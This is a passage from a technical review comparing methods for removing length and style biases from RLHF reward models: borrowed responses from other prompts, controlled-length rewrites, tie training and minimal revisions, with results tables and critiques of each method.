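In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) make new pairs by shuffling an existing dataset. They combine a prompt's own two responses with the chosen and rejected responses of two other prompts picked at random. The six responses form 15 pairs, including the original. Eight pairs match one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own response is labeled the better one even if it lost the original comparison. The other six contain two borrowed responses and are labeled as ties, with a target probability of 50%. For example, if the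 prompt asks why bread goes stale, an answer about bread beats an answer about tax returns, and two answers about tax returns tie.

Across the dataset, each response wins four of the pairs that mix own and borrowed responses and loses four. Anything a reader can see without the prompt, including length, is therefore equally common among winners and losers. This balances lengths without dropping a pair, and it also balances features that nobody has listed. (The re-pairing that Singhal and colleagues tried, which reduced the correlation between reward and length, works in a similar way.)

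Liu and colleagues justify the method with a causal diagram in which the label may depend both on how well each response serves the prompt and on artifacts such as length or bold text. If quality and artifacts always rise together, the data can't show whether artifacts affect the label, so the method separates them by shuffling. They claim to prove that no causal path from artifacts to the label remains. That holds for the labels of the constructed pairs, but the original pairs stay in the training set, still skewed, so what the reward model learns depends on the mix of original and constructed pairs.

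The original data consisted of 700,000 pairs from eight sources, and the chosen response was longer in about 60% of them. Most of the new pairs were too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on half of the new pairs, and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. With the original pairs, this gave 2.4 million in total. If the 1.7 million additions were exactly balanced, the longer response would be chosen about 53% of the time, but the average chosen response became shorter than the average rejected one. This is probably because a reward model that favours length makes many of its mistakes when a short relevant response is paired with a long irrelevant one, so the filter keeps pairs in which the shorter response was chosen.

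The table compares the two reward models, both built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The win rates are against GPT-4's responses on AlpacaEval and are not corrected for length.

| | Ordinary reward model | With rebuilt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
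| RewardBench, safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Best of 8, average characters | 3,072 | 1,770 |
| Best of 64, average characters | 2,992 | 1,770 |
| Best of 64, win rate | 57.6% | 63.0% |
| Policy trained with DPO, average characters | 2,416 | 1,723 |
| Policy trained with DPO, win rate | 41.1% | 43.3% |

Selected responses became over 40% shorter and still won more often. The policy's length-controlled win rate rose much more, from 33.5% to 52.5%. These results are strong, but the second reward model was trained on more than three times as many pairs. A control with equal numbers of pairs would show how much the extra data helped.

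Another test used an artifact unrelated to length. The researchers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen responses, trained both reward models again, and added the phrase at random to candidates for best-of-n selection. The model trained with rebuilt pairs picked candidates with the phrase less often than the ordinary model, although its training did not specify which artifact to ignore.

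### What a response to the wrong prompt can teach

Pairs with a borrowed response train the reward model to check whether a response addresses the prompt. In these pairs, the relevant response is always labeled as preferred, whether it was originally chosen or rejected. The model can therefore learn to tell which of two relevant responses is more accurate or complete only from the original pairs.

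Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone, and used the reconstruction error to measure how well the response fitted the prompt. On 300 pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety, the original response fitted better than a stylistic rewrite up to 87.7% of the time. The measure was no better than chance at telling the chosen response from the rejected one. Fit alone evidently does little to predict which of two relevant responses people prefer, although a trained reward model can learn a finer notion of fit, such as whether a response covers every part of a question.

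A wrong proof is as relevant to the prompt as a correct one, so the added pairs don't help the reward model tell them apart. This may be why accuracy on reasoning fell by 4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain why accuracy didn't rise but not why it fell.

Liu and colleagues assume that even the rejected response is acceptable for its own prompt, which may not hold for safety data. If that response contains dangerous instructions, the rebuilt pair still ranks it above a borrowed refusal, even though the refusal might have been the right reply. Lu and colleagues had a related problem. Because a refusal can look less relevant than a harmful answer, they switched off their correction in such cases. Accuracy on safety still rose with the rebuilt pairs, so any damage was smaller than the benefit.

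Removing the neutral pairs, in which both responses are borrowed, changed the policy's average length only from 1,723 to 1,722 characters, and its length-controlled win rate from 52.5% to 51.7%. The pairs of relevant and irrelevant responses were enough to produce the shorter outputs, even though the neutral pairs should affect length most directly, because neither response is favoured for its relevance.

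Neutral pairs also train the reward model to ignore some real differences in quality. Two answers about tax returns are equally useless to someone asking about bread, but one may be clear and the other incoherent. Labelling them a tie teaches the model to ignore clarity as well as length, at least when both answers are off topic.

### Rewrites at a different length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, rewrote responses instead of borrowing them. They sorted the responses in the same collection of 700,000 pairs into five length bands, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens. They then sampled 50,000 pairs in which the recorded winner fell into a higher length band than the loser.

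GPT-4o-mini produced two kinds of rewrite. Some kept the meaning but changed the length, by adding or cutting filler, repeating or removing sentences, or paraphrasing. The others stayed in the same length band but changed the meaning, by removing details, substituting facts or adding examples. There were about 945,000 rewrites in total, or 19 for every original pair.

The labels came from a reward model. When it preferred a long response A to a short response B, the researchers replaced A with a version that had the same meaning but B's length, or replaced B with a version as long as A. If the preference reversed in more than half of these comparisons, they concluded that length had decided the original preference. By this test, 47.4% of the pairs were biased. For those pairs, they trained a new reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also trained it to prefer original responses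 to rewrites with a changed meaning. The final set had 412,286 pairs.

For a length confound, the labels on the shortened responses are wrong if the raters were accurate. If a rater preferred A for its content, and the shortened A keeps that content, it is still better than B. It should remain the chosen response, which would give the pair matched lengths and the right label. The reversal shows that the reward model relied on length, but not that B is better. Where the reward model originally agreed with the recorded winner, the new label replaces a rater's judgement with that of a model that has just failed a test for bias. The correction suits data in which raters preferred A only because it was long.

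### Does a rewrite change only length?

The method also assumes that a rewrite can change length without changing anything else. Kim, Oh and Lee checked this with a classifier that judges whether a rewrite has the same meaning as its original. They trained it on the rewrites themselves, labeling each one by the instruction GPT-4o-mini had received. The classifier removed about 1% of the rewrites or fewer. It can detect a rewrite that looks as if it followed the other instruction, but not a loss of content that most shortened responses share, because those responses were its training examples of "same meaning".

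Shortening is likely to remove some content. The two responses in a pair could be up to three bands apart, so an answer of 400 tokens might have to be cut to 98, and filler rarely makes up three quarters of an answer.

Length also varies where it should stay fixed. Responses of 100 and 200 tokens count as equally long because they fall into the same band. In the paper's example of removing details, a sentence of 25 words becomes one of 18. The original always wins, so pairs of this type favour the longer response. Changing the meaning doesn't always make a response worse, either. In another example, the rewrite adds the titles of two hit songs to an answer about a musician. Many readers would consider this an improvement, but the training rule treats the rewrite as the worse response.

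Authorship may be the most serious leak, because in the comparisons with a changed meaning, which make up 52% of the training pairs, the original always wins and GPT-4o-mini's rewrite always loses. Even if rewrites won half of the other comparisons, a rule that always picks the original would be right 76% of the time, compared with 60% for the length rule in the source data.

The results are consistent with a reward model that stopped relying on length but did not get much better at judging content. The table compares the starting reward model, Odin, and two models trained on the rewritten pairs, all with 3 billion parameters. The last column uses Chatbot Arena comparisons in which human voters preferred the much shorter response.

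| | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Much shorter response won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Starting reward model | 48.6% | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Odin | 49.6% | 21.9% | 46.3% |
| Rewritten pairs, from the starting reward model | 50.6% | 27.6% | 49.3% |
| Rewritten pairs, from the base language model | 48.6% | 27.8% | 50.8% |

The starting model strongly favoured long responses, and training on the rewritten pairs removed that preference. Kim, Oh and Lee describe this as reducing length bias without harming general performance, but the starting model already performed poorly, and the trained model's 49.3% accuracy when the shorter response should win is no better than chance. Accuracy on the four RewardBench categories ranged from 33% to 72% before training and from 49% to 53% after. A version of the training that takes less compute, because it updates only small added layers,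 left accuracy on the Arena votes unchanged at about 25%.

The policies did better than expected from these figures. The two policies trained against the new reward models wrote responses about half as long as the policy trained against the starting one. They won 30.7% and 32.6% of comparisons with Llama 2 7B, while that policy won 28.5%. Against the stronger Llama 3 8B, the win rate rose from 3.4% to about 4.4%. Halving the length without lowering the win rate is an improvement, but it is hard to explain when the reward models score near chance on benchmarks. Perhaps they mainly stopped the policy from padding. The policy trained with Odin wrote equally short responses and won only 11.3%, but it used different software and training settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about the reward models.

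### Why ties reduce the length weight

Rewrites of equal quality have a more direct use. A long and a short version of the same answer form a tie, and in tie training each of the two is the chosen response half the time. Suppose the reward model gives w points per unit of length, and one version is d units longer. If nothing else differs, the longer version leads by m = w × d. The average loss on the tie is

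−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m).

This is smallest at m = 0, where both versions get the same score. Its slope with respect to the length weight w is

½ tanh(m/2) × d,

where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. If w is positive, so is the slope, and training lowers w. If w is negative, training raises it. The effect fades as w approaches zero, so ties alone don't push the weight past zero as length balancing can. They would also correct the preference for short solutions that appeared in mathematics.

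In a length-matched pair, d is zero and so is the slope, which is why length matching leaves w unchanged.

In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, the cue had a weight of 1.10 and length a weight of 0.85. Suppose each added tie has the same cue on both sides and the same length gap as an ordinary pair. Adding 100 ties lowers the best-fitting length weight to 0.74, adding 1,000 lowers it to 0.35, and adding 5,000 lowers it to about 0.10. The cue weight stays between 1.05 and 1.10 throughout. No finite number of ties reduces the length weight to zero, because the ordinary pairs still favour the longer response.

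This depends on the two versions being equally good. Suppose that expanding an answer by 100 words also adds a useful example worth 0.2 points of quality, and the reward model gives one point of score per point of quality. A tie label then trains the model to give both versions the same score, so the example and the extra words together must add nothing. If the ordinary pairs keep the quality weight at one, the ties push the length weight towards −0.2 per 100 words. If the expansion introduces mistakes instead, the ties push the length weight above zero.

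Ties made from rewrites can avoid the authorship problem. Lu and colleagues mention RATE, a method that corrects for imperfect rewrites by rewriting twice. Here, a model would expand a response, then shorten the expanded version. Both rewrites would have the model's style, so a tied pair of them would differ less in authorship than a pair that included the original. Either rewrite may still have lost or gained content.

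### Choosing the most useful ties

Because the slope depends on m, some ties are more useful for training than others. If the reward model already gives two versions the same score, training on them changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues use this in *Selective Tie Learning*. They first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then rank candidate ties by the absolute difference between its scores for the two responses. They keep the ties with the largest differences and train a new model on these and the ordinary pairs.

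A more exact method ranks ties by an estimate of how much each would reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features. The estimate requires the gradient of each tie and the curvature of the loss, which take a lot of computation for a language model. The more exact ranking matters when there are several irrelevant features, because a tie that reduces reliance on one can increase reliance on another. Moya, Matlia and colleagues prove that the simple ranking is the best available from score gaps alone, provided that the feature differences in the ties are normally distributed with the same pattern of correlations as in the ordinary pairs. If length were the only irrelevant feature and its weight were the same for every prompt, the simple ranking would pick the ties with the largest length gaps.

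The researchers tested both rankings with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 candidate ties. One task was the hotel choice described earlier. In the other, the safe response to a question was always the better one, and the researchers inserted blue diamond emojis into both responses, usually more into the safe one. The table shows accuracy on new pairs in which the irrelevant features no longer predict the winner.

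| | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest score gaps | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

In the hotel task, 500 selected ties did better than 1,000 random ones, so selection reduced the number of ties needed by more than half. When the correlation was reversed, accuracy on hotels was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. On emojis, it was 68.4% and 59.3%. The more resource-intensive ranking did about as well on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis. A single run with Qwen3 4B also showed gains.

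As with length balancing, removing the shortcut can reduce accuracy where the shortcut still works. On pairs with the original correlation, training with all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% in the emoji task but made no difference in the hotel task.

Continuing to train a finished model on ties worked less well than training with ties from the start. The researchers measured reliance on irrelevant features by the average squared difference in score between hotels of equal value. This was 27.4 without ties and 0.5 after training from the start with all the ties. Continued training of the finished model improved its accuracy but left the measure at 32.8. Developers who want to repair an existing reward model therefore need to check how it scores ties as well as its accuracy.

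Neither task involved length. The hotel ties were exact because the researchers had defined a hotel's value, and the emoji ties were nearly exact because deleting the diamonds restores the original text. There is no comparable way to add 200 words to an answer without changing its quality. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to construct reliable ties in ordinary preference data, and this matters more when a rule selects among the ties. If an expanded answer is better, the reward model may rightly score it much higher, and the rule will then select the pair, wrongly labelled a tie, as one of the most useful.

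### Minimal revisions

Developers can also build a pair by improving a response while keeping most of its text. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2024) have a stronger model revise a weaker model's response with as few changes as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. Because the two share their topic, structure and much of their wording, they have far fewer irrelevant differences than two independently written answers.

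Minimal edits don't guarantee equal length. Correcting a date doesn't change the length, but deleting a false claim shortens the response and adding a missing step lengthens it. If 60% of the revisions make a response longer and 40% make it shorter, length-rule accuracy is 60% no matter how small the changes are, the same as in the data that Liu and colleagues started from. The headings experiment by Geng and colleagues showed that a small but consistent difference can have a large effect.

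Before training, developers should compute length-rule accuracy and the average change in length separately for each kind of edit. If most edits add text, they could set a word limit for revisions, but that can force the reviser to cut something useful to make room for a correction. They could instead add pairs that label padded and unpadded versions of the same response as ties, which leaves the informative edits unchanged.

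Authorship may also confound these pairs, in the opposite direction from the rewritten pairs above, because the stronger model's phrasing appears only in chosen responses, though a small edit contains less of it than a whole response.

### How the four methods compare

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it needs | What can leak back in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses borrowed from other prompts | The mix of lengths and styles among winners and losers | An existing dataset and extra training | The skew of the original pairs |
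| Rewrites at controlled lengths | Meaning or approximate length, depending on the rewrite | A capable rewriter, a check on meaning and correct labels | Lost details, gaps within length bands, the rewriter's style |
| Ties | Quality | Pairs known to be equally good | Real differences in quality, and artifacts the ties don't vary |
| Minimal revisions | Topic, structure and most wording | A model that can improve the response | Longer edits, the reviser's style |

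Borrowed responses are the easiest of the four to obtain, because they require no rewriting and no decision about which artifacts to remove. They also have the best evidence for shortening language models' outputs. Ties have the clearest effect on a known length rule, but the experiments with them used features that a program can change without affecting quality. Nobody seems to have compared the four methods on the same preference data.

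Such a comparison would need test pairs made separately from the training pairs. If the same model rewrites both, a reward model can do well by recognising that model's writing patterns. People could instead write some of the test answers, padding some without saying anything new and adding a missing fact to others.
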